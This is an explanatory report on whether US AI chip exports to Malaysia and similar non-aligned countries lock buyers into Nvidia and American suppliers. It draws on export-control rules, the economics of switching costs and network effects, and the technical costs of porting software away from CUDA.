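# Whether selling AI chips to Malaysia and similar countries locks in American suppliers

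## The argument, the chips and the countries in question

The lock-in argument for AI chip exports is that a country that fills its data centres with American chips will keep buying American technology for years. US officials and American chipmakers make this argument mainly about countries that both the United States and China are courting. Malaysia is the main example. It imports its AI chips, its data-centre industry has grown rapidly since 2021, and many of that industry's customers are Chinese. Critics doubt that the sales create any lasting tie, and they point out that Chinese companies use many of the chips and that smugglers take some to China.

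### AI chips, and why most of them are Nvidia's

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations used to train and run AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, which requires doing the same simple calculation for millions of pixels at once. Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which can also be divided into many simple calculations done at the same time. Operators mount the chips in servers, link thousands of servers in a data centre, and use the computing time themselves or rent it out. The industry measures a data centre's capacity by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW).

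Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the trade. Fortune (2026) put its share of the world market for the GPUs that train the most capable models at roughly 85%. The reasons are mainly its fast hardware and CUDA, its software platform for programming its GPUs. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, well before the current boom, and a lot of AI code was written with it. CUDA runs only on Nvidia chips, so a developer who wants to use another make of chip must find or write a substitute for whatever depends on it. Programmers call this porting, and the effort it takes is central to the dispute over lock-in.

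People in this debate also use the term "AI stack" for the layers of an AI system (chips, data centres, models and applications), which can come from different countries. BenarNews' *Malaysia challenges US suspicions about country as hub for banned AI chips* reports that Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek could raise demand for Malaysian data centres. Those data centres could well run the Chinese models on Nvidia chips.

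### What US export controls forbid

An export control is a legal requirement to get the government's permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American controls on chips. It rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Exporters need a licence to send chips above a set level to China.

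Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told its clients. Nvidia therefore needed a licence to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, even while it could sell the same chip to a Malaysian company without one.

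US law also applies to the chip after the sale. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, which may be legal or may need a licence. Diversion is moving a chip sold to a permitted country or user to one that US rules forbid. With remote access, only data crosses the border. An engineer in Beijing, for example, can train a model over the internet on a server in Malaysia that the engineer's employer does not own. BIS did not issue a rule aimed at large-scale remote access by Chinese companies until November 2026. It is debatable how far the older rules already covered such arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the bureau's assertions on that point as significant but contestable.

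### The lock-in claim, link by link

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share," according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He meant share of the whole stack, with most of the world using American chips, models and applications. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, would count 80% of the world on the American stack as winning and 80% on the Chinese stack as losing, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet.

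The aim is older than the Trump administration. When President Biden's officials announced limits on chip exports to most of the world in January 2025, the White House (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The two administrations wanted the same result but disagreed about how many chips to sell to get it. Even in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release for a restrictive rule, officials said they were committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

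To get from a single sale to that result, five things have to happen:

1. An American company sells a chip to a buyer in Malaysia, for instance a data-centre operator in Johor, the state next to Singapore.
2. The chip stays in Malaysia, and people there use it.
3. Those users build up code and skills that depend on Nvidia's software.
4. When the chips age, the owner buys Nvidia again, even though a rival offers something better or cheaper.
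5. American models and applications spread along with the hardware, and American influence with them.

Each step needs different evidence. Sales figures show whether step 1 happened. Trade records and inspections bear on step 2, the cost of porting on step 3, and the choice of models on step 5. Step 4 is the hardest to observe. A buyer is locked in only if it turns down a better offer because of the cost of switching, but a company that returns to Nvidia may simply think Nvidia still makes the best chip. In that case, its loyalty would last only until a competitor caught up.

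A claim that needs all five steps is also less likely to hold than any one of them. If, for illustration, each of the four steps after the sale has an independent 80% chance of succeeding, all four will succeed about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Supporters also have a more modest argument that relies only on the first step. When a buyer orders from Nvidia instead of Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, Huawei has less money to spend on improving its products. Axios reported that Krishnan used this reasoning to defend chip sales to China itself. The argument could be correct even if no buyer were locked in, but it assumes that Huawei had chips to sell to that buyer.

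### The case against

Critics first ask who uses the chips. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, but people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 GW of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. When the user is a Chinese company, that company keeps the code, the skills and the resulting model, while Malaysia gets rent and construction work. At the event that Axios covered, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made a related point about direct sales to China. He argued that the chips help to improve Chinese models, which then compete for the market share that Washington wants.

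Some chips that reach Malaysia and similar countries are shipped on to China, so they do not tie buyers there to American suppliers. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

Another objection is that even buyers who keep and use their chips have reason to look for other suppliers if they depend on a foreign one, especially when its government keeps changing the terms. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early-2025 study from a Washington think tank, warned of a "Third Way", in which a group of countries under American chip limits might build a modest AI stack of their own and slowly drift out of US control. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) advises middle powers to spread their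 digital infrastructure across like-minded states. In Fulcrum's *Saving Malaysia's AI Dream Amid Shifting US Tech and Trade Policies*, the economist Tham Siew Yean recommended that Malaysia use more chip suppliers. These predictions and recommendations show a wish to leave American suppliers, but not that any country could do so.

On one point, the two camps are addressing different questions. A Chinese engineer who rents Nvidia chips in Johor still writes code for CUDA, so the sale may well make a Chinese company, rather than a Malaysian one, dependent on Nvidia. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the purpose was to sell chips or to win over Malaysia.

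### Is Malaysia "China-aligned"?

The label can refer to a country's diplomacy, the technology it buys, or the customers in its data centres. Whether it fits Malaysia depends on which of these is meant, and the people who come closest to using it are mostly talking about technology. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei servers, and Sacks responded that "the full Chinese stack is here", as Sherwood News reported. The government withdrew its backing the next day, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim called the country "fiercely independent", according to Domino Theory. *Courting the "compute neutrals"*, by Seer and Tseng, two analysts at a think tank funded by Taiwan's government, has a subtitle about pulling Southeast Asia out of "China's AI orbit", but its text more carefully describes Malaysia as "compute neutral", neither a Western outpost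 nor a proxy for Beijing.

US regulators have not classed Malaysia as aligned with China. The January 2025 rule put it in a broad middle tier with India, Israel and Switzerland. In November 2026, BIS singled out five countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

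Anwar rejects the label. In an interview that month, the prime minister said people suggest "that I'm tilting a bit towards China", but "It's not true". He added that Beijing is generally easier to deal with, and that Malaysia will respect the conditions Washington places on American companies while continuing to work with Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026).

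Malaysia has technology and trade ties with both China and the United States. A regional consultant told BenarNews in 2025 that Huawei was building Malaysia's second 5G network. Malaysia and China signed several cooperation memorandums that April, and by September 2026 Malaysia was again considering Huawei hardware for a national AI project, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Anwar puts electronics, including chips, at 26% of Malaysia's exports to the United States. Seer and Tseng expected roughly $150 billion in trade and investment under the trade agreement between the two countries. CSIS counted $6.5 billion of planned investment by the American software company Oracle and a $4.3 billion partnership between Nvidia and YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate.

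Malaysia has also cooperated with Washington on enforcement, within limits. In March 2025 the trade minister said the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). That July, Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country. After the November 2026 rule, the current minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply. But Malaysia requires no licence to import the chips, so it has few records of who holds them. The News International reported on December 1 that Malaysia had asked Washington for the importers' names (*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

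Malaysia and similar countries are better described as "non-aligned." The lock-in argument matters most for such countries because they could choose either American or Chinese suppliers. A country already committed to China would be unlikely to buy from American suppliers, and a firm American ally would hardly need to be locked in.

### The size of the boom, and the other countries

In 2021 Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment, 0.4% of all the investment it approved that year. Teoh reported that it approved RM95.8 billion (about $24 billion) in the first half of 2026 alone, 43.9% of the total. Much of what has been approved is still to be built. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021 and 117 approved projects.

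Capacity is a better guide to how many chips the country can use. Using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, CSIS put capacity at 100 MW in 2023 and expected it to reach about 3.5 GW by 2027. Nearly half of the 2027 total would be suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips. That projection now looks ambitious, as the industry's current figure is 1.4 GW. Bankers told Teoh in November that lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for new projects while waiting for clarity from Washington.

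The same question applies to other intermediary markets, meaning countries outside the US and China that buy American chips and may host Chinese users or pass chips on. Chinese companies have trained models in data centres in Singapore and Thailand as well as Malaysia. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, over alleged diversion, which it denies. Indonesia is also on the November 2026 list, and CSIS named it among the countries that had based their AI ambitions on getting more computing power.

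Washington is keen to sell to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because they invest heavily in AI, but wary because they stand outside the West's intelligence-sharing arrangements. They may be a better test of the lock-in claim than Malaysia. A state that trains its own models on its own chips builds up software it would have to convert and staff it would have to retrain if it changed supplier, whereas a data-centre landlord in Johor whose tenants bring their own code has much less to lose by switching.

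### Timeline

American policy changed direction several times in four years, and Malaysia's own rules changed in between.

- October 7, 2022: BIS issues controls on advanced computing chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) recounted when it revised them a year later.
- November 17, 2023: The licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries takes effect.
- January 15, 2025: The Biden administration's worldwide rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), appears in the Federal Register.
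- May 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that rule.
- July 2025: Malaysia introduces its permit requirement for exports of American AI chips.
- January 15, 2026: Washington eases its licensing policy for some chip sales to China, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- November 19, 2026: The rule on remote access and on exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil takes effect.

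## When a hardware buyer becomes locked in

Economists developed most of the theory of lock-in in the 1980s, using examples such as typewriters, airline loyalty schemes and computer software. They describe two forces that can keep a buyer with a supplier: switching costs, which come from the buyer's own past investments, and network effects, which come from what everyone else uses. Both apply to AI chips, but they affect some buyers much more strongly than others.

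### Switching costs

In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2004) traced switching costs to any investment in one seller that the customer would have to repeat with another. Someone who changes software has to learn the new package, and an airline passenger who changes carrier starts with no frequent-flyer miles. For a buyer of AI chips, the main investments of this kind are code written for CUDA and engineers' experience with it.

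Sellers compete hard for customers they expect to keep. They offer a low price at first and a high one later, which Klemperer calls "bargain-then-ripoff". In the simplest models, the early discount exactly offsets the later overcharge, but he notes that it usually doesn't work out so well for the buyer, and most models predict that switching costs raise sellers' profits. A Malaysian data-centre operator that expects to depend on Nvidia should therefore ask for a discount at the start, though whether it gets one depends on how much Nvidia needs the order.

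However, switching costs do not guarantee a supplier a permanent share of the market. A company that charges old and new customers the same price must choose between a high price, which earns more from existing customers, and a low price, which attracts new ones. Companies with many existing customers tend to choose the high price, so a newcomer can undercut them and win buyers who have nothing to port. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, which tends to shrink large market shares. It matters in Malaysia because much of the approved data-centre capacity is still to be built, and some operators will be buying their first chips.

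### When it pays to leave

At each purchase, a buyer can compare the gain from choosing a rival with the cost of leaving its present supplier. It switches if:

N × a + S > C

- N is the number of chips the buyer is about to order.
- a is the rival's advantage per chip, in dollars. It is what the buyer would save on the same amount of work, so if the rival's chips are slower, a must allow for the extra chips and electricity.
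- S is any subsidy for switching, minus any subsidy for staying.
- C is the one-off cost of switching, beyond what the buyer would have spent anyway on a new generation of its present supplier's chips.

Few studies measure switching costs directly, according to Klemperer, because these costs differ from customer to customer and outsiders cannot observe them. The following example therefore uses invented figures. Suppose Nvidia charges $35,000 per chip, a rival can do equal work for 10% less, and porting each buyer's software would cost $20 million. There is no subsidy. One buyer needs 10,000 chips and another needs 1,000.

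| | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of buying from Nvidia again | $350 million | $35 million |
| Saving from the rival's lower price | $35 million | $3.5 million |
| Porting cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Result of switching | $15 million gain | $16.5 million loss |
| Discount needed to break even | 5.7% | 57% |

Only the large buyer switches suppliers, although the small buyer received the same offer, because porting is largely a fixed cost. Once programmers have rewritten a program for the rival's chip, it can run on ten chips or ten thousand, so a large buyer pays less per chip for the rewriting. At a saving of $3,500 per chip, a buyer must order about 5,700 chips to recover the cost of porting.

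Some costs, such as new cabling and cooling equipment, do rise with the number of chips. If they added $1,000 per chip, the break-even order would rise to 8,000 chips. If they added more than $3,500 per chip, no buyer of any size would leave.

The example also assumes that both buyers have the same amount of code to port. A small company that runs a popular model on standard software may have hardly any, so it could leave as easily as a large one. Small buyers could also share the work. If ten buyers with 1,000 chips each used the same code and split one $20 million porting project, each would pay $2 million and come out $1.5 million ahead. Small buyers are most locked in when they have a lot of specialised code that nobody else needs.

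### Why buyers may stay when all would gain by leaving

Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, explain that switching costs give a seller power over customers who have already bought, while network effects give it power over other customers too. A telephone has a direct network effect, since each new subscriber is another person to call. Computer hardware usually has an indirect one, because more users encourage programmers to write more software for the machine, which benefits every user. CUDA's network effect is also indirect, as its users gain from the tools that others write and from the supply of engineers who already know it.

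To include this in the switching condition, let M be the number of buyers on the same platform and g the value to each buyer of having one other buyer there. A buyer that leaves alone loses g for each of the other M − 1 buyers, so it switches only if:

N × a + S > C + g × (M − 1)

If all the buyers switch together, none of them loses the benefits of the network, so the last term disappears and each buyer has to cover only its own switching cost.

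Suppose, again with invented figures, there are eleven buyers like the large one above, and each gains $2 million from every other buyer on its platform. A buyer that leaves alone gains $15 million on the chips but loses $20 million in network benefits, so it stays. If all eleven moved together, they would keep their network benefits and each would be $15 million better off.

The arrangement would end if two buyers left. A third would then give up its links with the eight remaining buyers, worth $16 million, and gain links with the two that had left, worth $4 million. With the $15 million from the chips, it would be $3 million ahead, so it would leave without being paid to, and the rest would follow. A rival could start the process by paying the first buyer slightly more than $5 million and the second slightly more than $1 million. This assumes that each buyer looks only at who has already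 left. Buyers who expected the others to follow might need no payment.

Buyers' expectations can also favour the present supplier. Klemperer recounts an argument by the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro that if everyone believes a company could make the best product, buyers will choose it because they expect it to win back any customers it loses. The company may then never have to make the best product or offer a low price. A data-centre operator might stay with Nvidia while a rival's chip was better if it expected Nvidia to regain the lead in the next generation.

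The network around CUDA is also worldwide. Even if every data centre in Malaysia changed supplier together, their users would no longer share a platform with most of the world's CUDA programmers. And because the network is so large, one more Malaysian customer adds little to its strength. The network effect is therefore a better reason to expect Malaysia to stay with Nvidia than to expect sales to Malaysia to keep other countries with Nvidia.

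### Typewriters and the evidence for lock-in

A market with network effects can settle on one product because of small events early on. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled two technologies, A and B, that become more valuable as more people adopt them. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. In a numerical version of the model, each buyer's favourite starts with a value of 10 and the other technology with 8, and every ten adoptions add 1 to a technology's value. If A happens to get more than 20 adoptions ahead, buyers who naturally prefer B also choose A, and B gets no new customers from then on.

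The technology that becomes locked in may not be the best available. Arthur also considered a case in which A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to each later buyer. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 with the same number of adoptions. Arthur wrote in the abstract of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo such an outcome. An inducement too small to close the gap has no effect.

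The best-known real case is the standard QWERTY typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that it won because of timing. Touch typing began to spread in the late 1880s, and from the start it used the QWERTY layout of Remington's machines. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists were available, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY even though the original mechanical reason for the layout was disappearing. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists were retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout, and their higher productivity covered the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

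Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* that QWERTY was worse. Their later survey, *Path Dependence* (1998), reported that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak had supervised the Navy study and that the study's design favoured his keyboard. It also described how home users quickly moved to VHS video cassettes, which recorded for longer than Sony's Beta, despite Beta's two-year head start. The survey concluded that proven cases of markets stuck with an inferior product are rare or nonexistent.

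They also objected to Arthur's model. If B will eventually be worth more, its owner can afford to cut prices for early customers. A large user may profit from adopting B whatever anyone else does, and buyers who can see that B has a future need not choose A. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned or promoted either technology, which describes AI chips poorly because Nvidia and Huawei each own their products and can cut prices to win customers. The two sides disagree about foresight, since Arthur held that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

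The economic historian Puffert reviews the dispute in *Path Dependence* and accepts that the experiments David relied on were dubious. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%. But Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's explanation of how typing lessons gave QWERTY its lead. He also argues that people often cannot foresee which technology will turn out better, so a market can settle on one before anyone knows.

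Liebowitz and Margolis's objection weakens the American argument less than it first appears to, because they use "lock-in" in a narrower sense. They accept that past choices persist, but doubt that buyers stay with a worse product when they know of a better one and would gain more from switching than it would cost. The buyer with 1,000 chips in the example above is not making that mistake, since switching would cost $20 million and save only $3.5 million. But it still buys from Nvidia, which is what American officials want. They care about which supplier wins, and Puffert notes that the objection does little to answer that question.

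The histories of VHS and QWERTY suggest that lock-in has a limit. VHS overcame Beta's head start because it offered something customers clearly wanted, while a keyboard layout that was only a few per cent better did not displace QWERTY. A chip supplier may likewise keep its position against a slightly better rival but lose it to a much better one.

QWERTY also differs from CUDA in who benefits from the standard. Rival typewriter makers cheaply put the QWERTY layout on their own machines, so the standard survived without tying anyone to Remington. Nvidia owns CUDA and restricts it to its own chips. If a competitor found a cheap way to run CUDA code on different hardware, data centres could change supplier without programmers having to change their habits.

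### How long a purchase can bind a buyer

An owner that has paid for a chip will usually keep it even when a better one appears, because running it costs only electricity and upkeep, while replacing it means buying new hardware. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, because it lasts only as long as the equipment. In Arthur's 1983 model, buyers also keep their machines until they wear out and then choose again.

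Company accounts give a rough idea of when buyers face that choice. Businesses spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call its useful life. In the latest annual reports collected in *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026), Alphabet generally uses six years and Meta five to five and a half. Amazon uses six years for most servers and five for some. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out GPUs, uses six, and Microsoft gives a range of two to six. These figures cover servers in general, since none of the companies reports GPUs separately.

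Companies' figures for the useful life of servers are also estimates, and people dispute them. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, reports that server lives of three or four years used to be common. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life of some equipment from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, and took charges of about $920 million on equipment it decided to retire early. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the industry will understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. He argues that useful life reflects each company's own replacement plans, so two companies can give different figures for the same server and both be right.

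The hardware can last longer than the accounts suggest. Zeoli (2026) found in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google's cloud service kept Nvidia's P100 chip for nine years after its launch, and Microsoft's kept the V100 for eight. In a research cluster with 608 of Nvidia's later H100 chips, operators replaced them at a rate of 0.82% a year. But a chip that still works may not be worth keeping. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that competitors with newer and cheaper computing can undercut its owner.

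On these figures, a chip installed in Johor in 2026 would reach the end of its accounting life in 2031 or 2032, and might run until about 2035. It can therefore fill space in a data centre for five to nine years without any lock-in. A buyer that is expanding its data centre can try a rival supplier sooner, because it orders new chips while the old ones are still running.

Old equipment can influence those later orders. Railways replace track and trains at different times, as Puffert notes, so each new part has to fit the old ones, and a track gauge can outlast everything originally built for it. Similarly, a data centre that replaces a few racks at a time may stay with Nvidia so that its software runs on all of them. A complete refit gives the owner less reason to stay. New chips may need new buildings, power and cooling, according to Rajgopal, and an owner already paying for these loses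 less by changing supplier at the same time.

Porting costs are also easier to recover over several generations of chips. The small buyer in the example saves $3.5 million per purchase, so it would need six purchases to recover $20 million, even ignoring interest. With five years between purchases, the sixth would come 25 years after the first. A larger discount or software that made porting cheaper would shorten the wait.

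Buyers who foresee lock-in can prepare for it by writing code that runs on several kinds of chip or by giving a second supplier part of each order. These precautions cost money at the start but reduce C later. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, wants American exports to create "lasting path dependency", but he warns that governments that care about their independence may refuse to join if the American programme looks designed to trap its customers. He says contracts that forbid a move to Chinese technology, as in the UAE's deal, could backfire in this way.

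A government can also pay for buyers to switch suppliers. In the example, the small buyer would switch for a subsidy of just over $16.5 million, nearly half the price of its original order, while the large buyer would switch without one. Subsidising many small buyers separately would be expensive, so a government that wanted a whole country to switch would do better to pay once for software that all of them could use. Washington can likewise subsidise buyers who stay with American suppliers, and Leicht recommends spending public money to make American systems cheaper.

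### Is a chip more like a generator or a utility?

CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues in its commentary *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) that selling AI chips to China would not create lasting dependence, because the chips are more like generators than electricity from a utility. A utility controls the supply and price of electricity for as long as the customer is connected. The maker of a generator can't control what the owner powers with it, and the owner can later replace it or add another source.

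The comparison with a generator is right about how little control the seller has after the sale. A chip in Malaysia keeps working whether or not its owner buys from Nvidia again, and Nvidia cannot raise the price of a chip it has already sold. Chip owners have to buy a replacement when the chip wears out, as generator owners do.

The comparison with a generator is less accurate about what the machine produces. Electricity is the same whoever made the generator, so a factory can change generators without changing its equipment, but a data centre that changes its make of chip must port software. CNAS concedes that building on Nvidia's software and hardware creates "a degree of path dependence", though it points to American AI companies that have reduced their reliance on Nvidia. The chipmaker's decisions also affect owners after the sale. Zeoli notes that version 13.0 of CUDA, released in August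 2025, dropped support for Nvidia's eight-year-old Volta chips. Owners could keep using them only with older software.

How well the comparison fits also depends on what the United States sells. Leicht describes a "full-stack" export in which American companies build and run a data centre abroad that serves American AI systems. Its customers would rely on those companies every day, as they do on a utility. An operator that buys chips and runs them itself has more freedom. Evidence about one kind of sale is therefore of little use in judging the other, even if both involve the same chips.

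### The owner, the tenant and the developer

In David's typewriter story, offices bought the machines, schools taught typing, and typists owned the skill. An office had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another employer. Interests in an AI data centre are similarly divided among the company that owns the chips, the tenant that rents them and the developers who write the software.

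A data center owner has invested in chips, cabling and cooling, but it is only as dependent on Nvidia as its tenants are. It may have no AI code of its own to rewrite, but if it switched to another company's chips, it could lose every tenant that needs Nvidia's CUDA software. The lost rent might exceed what it saved on hardware. If those tenants left for some other reason, such as a change in US rules, the owner could choose its next chips much more freely.

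A tenant's switching costs come from its code and its rental contract. It may depend heavily on Nvidia but not on Malaysia, since it can move the same code to Nvidia chips in Thailand or Indonesia when the contract ends. Developers are even more mobile because they take their knowledge of CUDA from job to job. A company that pays to retrain them may lose them to a competitor, just as the offices in David's account could lose the typists they retrained.

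The division between who owns the chips and who writes the software also affects whether a worthwhile switch happens. In the example with 10,000 chips, changing supplier saves $35 million and costs $20 million. If one company owns the chips and writes the software, it keeps the $15 million difference, so it has good reason to switch. If the owner rents the chips to a single tenant, the owner receives the saving but the tenant pays for the porting, so the tenant will agree only if its rent falls by at least $20 million. If ten tenants must each spend $20 million to port their own code, the total cost is $200 million and the switch no longer makes sense. Even if its owner writes no CUDA code, a data centre with many tenants can therefore be harder to move away from Nvidia than one of the same size with a single tenant.

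## What it takes to leave Nvidia's chips and software

Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free framework that began at Meta, and never program the chip directly. A single line of PyTorch can multiply two large tables of numbers. PyTorch passes that job to a library, which starts a small program on the chip, and networking software moves the results to other chips. On Nvidia hardware, Nvidia supplies most of the software below PyTorch. How hard it is for a customer to switch therefore depends largely on how much its own code relies directly on that lower-level software.

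### The layers of dependence

Kernels are the small programs that do the calculations on a chip. A CUDA kernel specifies how thousands of threads divide the work, where they keep their data and when they wait for one another. The mathematics stays the same on another chip, but programmers have to rewrite the code for the new hardware. *Kaizen* (2026), a paper on testing translated scientific software, describes converting kernels by hand as laborious and prone to error. Programmers also tune kernels to one chip's memory and arithmetic units, so a converted kernel can give correct answers and still be too slow to use. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs, made its programming language similar to CUDA so that tools can convert much of the code. Moving to chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei takes more rewriting.

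Libraries are collections of ready-made kernels and related tools. Nvidia's include cuDNN for neural networks, cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic and NCCL for passing data between chips. Rivals offer counterparts, and Amazon has been making its libraries open source, according to SemiAnalysis. A program that calls only common functions needs few changes to switch. If the new library lacks a function, someone has to write it, or the work may shift to the server's ordinary processor without warning and run far more slowly.

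PyTorch code itself mostly carries over. Moving it to Amazon's newest AI chip, Trainium3, can take a one-line change, according to the summary of a press visit in daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*. Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026) agrees that Amazon has removed an important obstacle, but lists others that remain, including CUDA-specific kernels and gaps in the test version of Amazon's software. Both accounts can be right, because one line may be enough for a program written entirely in standard PyTorch, but it doesn't convert kernels that a company wrote itself.

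Networking matters once a model is too large for one chip. Nvidia's NVLink connects a group of chips through switches, so each can reach any other. SemiAnalysis explains that Amazon's Trainium and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) use direct links between chips instead. Engineers who switch from Nvidia can keep the general methods for dividing a model among chips, but they have to work out a new division that suits the new connections, then test it at full scale.

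Staff also have to learn the new chip's tools and faults. Their knowledge of designing and training models still applies, but their experience tuning and debugging Nvidia systems becomes less useful. This can be the largest cost of switching. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) cites a field study of large models on a non-GPU chip, in which patching, tuning and operating the system cost more than acquiring the hardware.

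### Running a model and training one

A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a description of the calculations to perform on them. Both can move to any chip with enough memory and suitable software. Running the model means calculating forward from the user's question to the answer. Training also involves working backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, and a large model requires thousands of chips to work in coordination for weeks. A small numerical error that would hardly affect one answer can build up over a training run and spoil the result.

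People who run a popular open model can also use porting work that others have done. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, released its Qwen3.5 model on February 16, 2026. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports a first benchmark on AMD's MI355X chip four days later. By May 19, newer versions of the software used to run the model had raised its output per chip by up to 19 times. A data centre could have run the model on AMD hardware within a week of its release, but at some settings it would have wasted most of the chips' capacity. Three months later, it could have gained the improvement by updating its software.

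Training takes more adaptation. After DeepSeek released V4-Flash in April 2026, AMD published instructions for training the model on its MI355X chip. V4-Flash mixes three kinds of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, and sends each piece of text through a selection of 256 specialised parts. These features break assumptions in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's standard training program. Some of the extra engineering would have been necessary on Nvidia chips too, because the model's design was new, so not all of it can be attributed to switching.

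### AI laboratories with more than one kind of chip

Google has gone furthest in moving away from Nvidia. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, relied on Nvidia GPUs for early breakthroughs and now trains its Gemini models on TPUs, according to CNAS. Google has used TPUs, which it designs itself, in its own data centres since 2015. It also writes the chips' software and builds the models, so its engineers can change any of the three when they don't work well together, an arrangement few other companies could copy.

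Anthropic is a closer comparison for an ordinary buyer because it did not design the chips it moved to. CNAS notes that it first trained Claude on Nvidia GPUs and later shifted most of its computing elsewhere. In April 2026 Anthropic said it trained and ran Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and named Amazon's cloud business as its primary training provider. More than a million Trainium2 chips run Claude, according to daily.dev. Moving to Trainium took deep engineering, since Anthropic uses its own kernels and serving software on those chips.

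AMD became Anthropic's fourth chip supplier under a deal announced in July 2026. Anthropic will use up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next GPUs to train and serve Claude, and AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* reported that by August, Claude ran on chips from all four suppliers and Anthropic was designing one of its own.

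Anthropic still uses Nvidia's chips. Later that month it agreed to spend $45 billion over six years renting computers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to a Reuters report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Anthropic Bet Tens of Billions on AMD*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists much larger agreements, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another 5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. Anthropic can run its models on other makes of chip, so the Nvidia deal is probably not a sign of lock-in.

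OpenAI and Meta are spreading their orders too. OpenAI has a deal for 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and in June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running models that it designed with Broadcom and planned to deploy in late 2026. Meta planned to put its own Iris chip into production in September. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta uses Nvidia, AMD and in-house chips together to reduce costs and avoid lock-in, although its long history of Nvidia-specific work makes this harder. It also describes how Meta adapted its systems to train on AMD GPUs.

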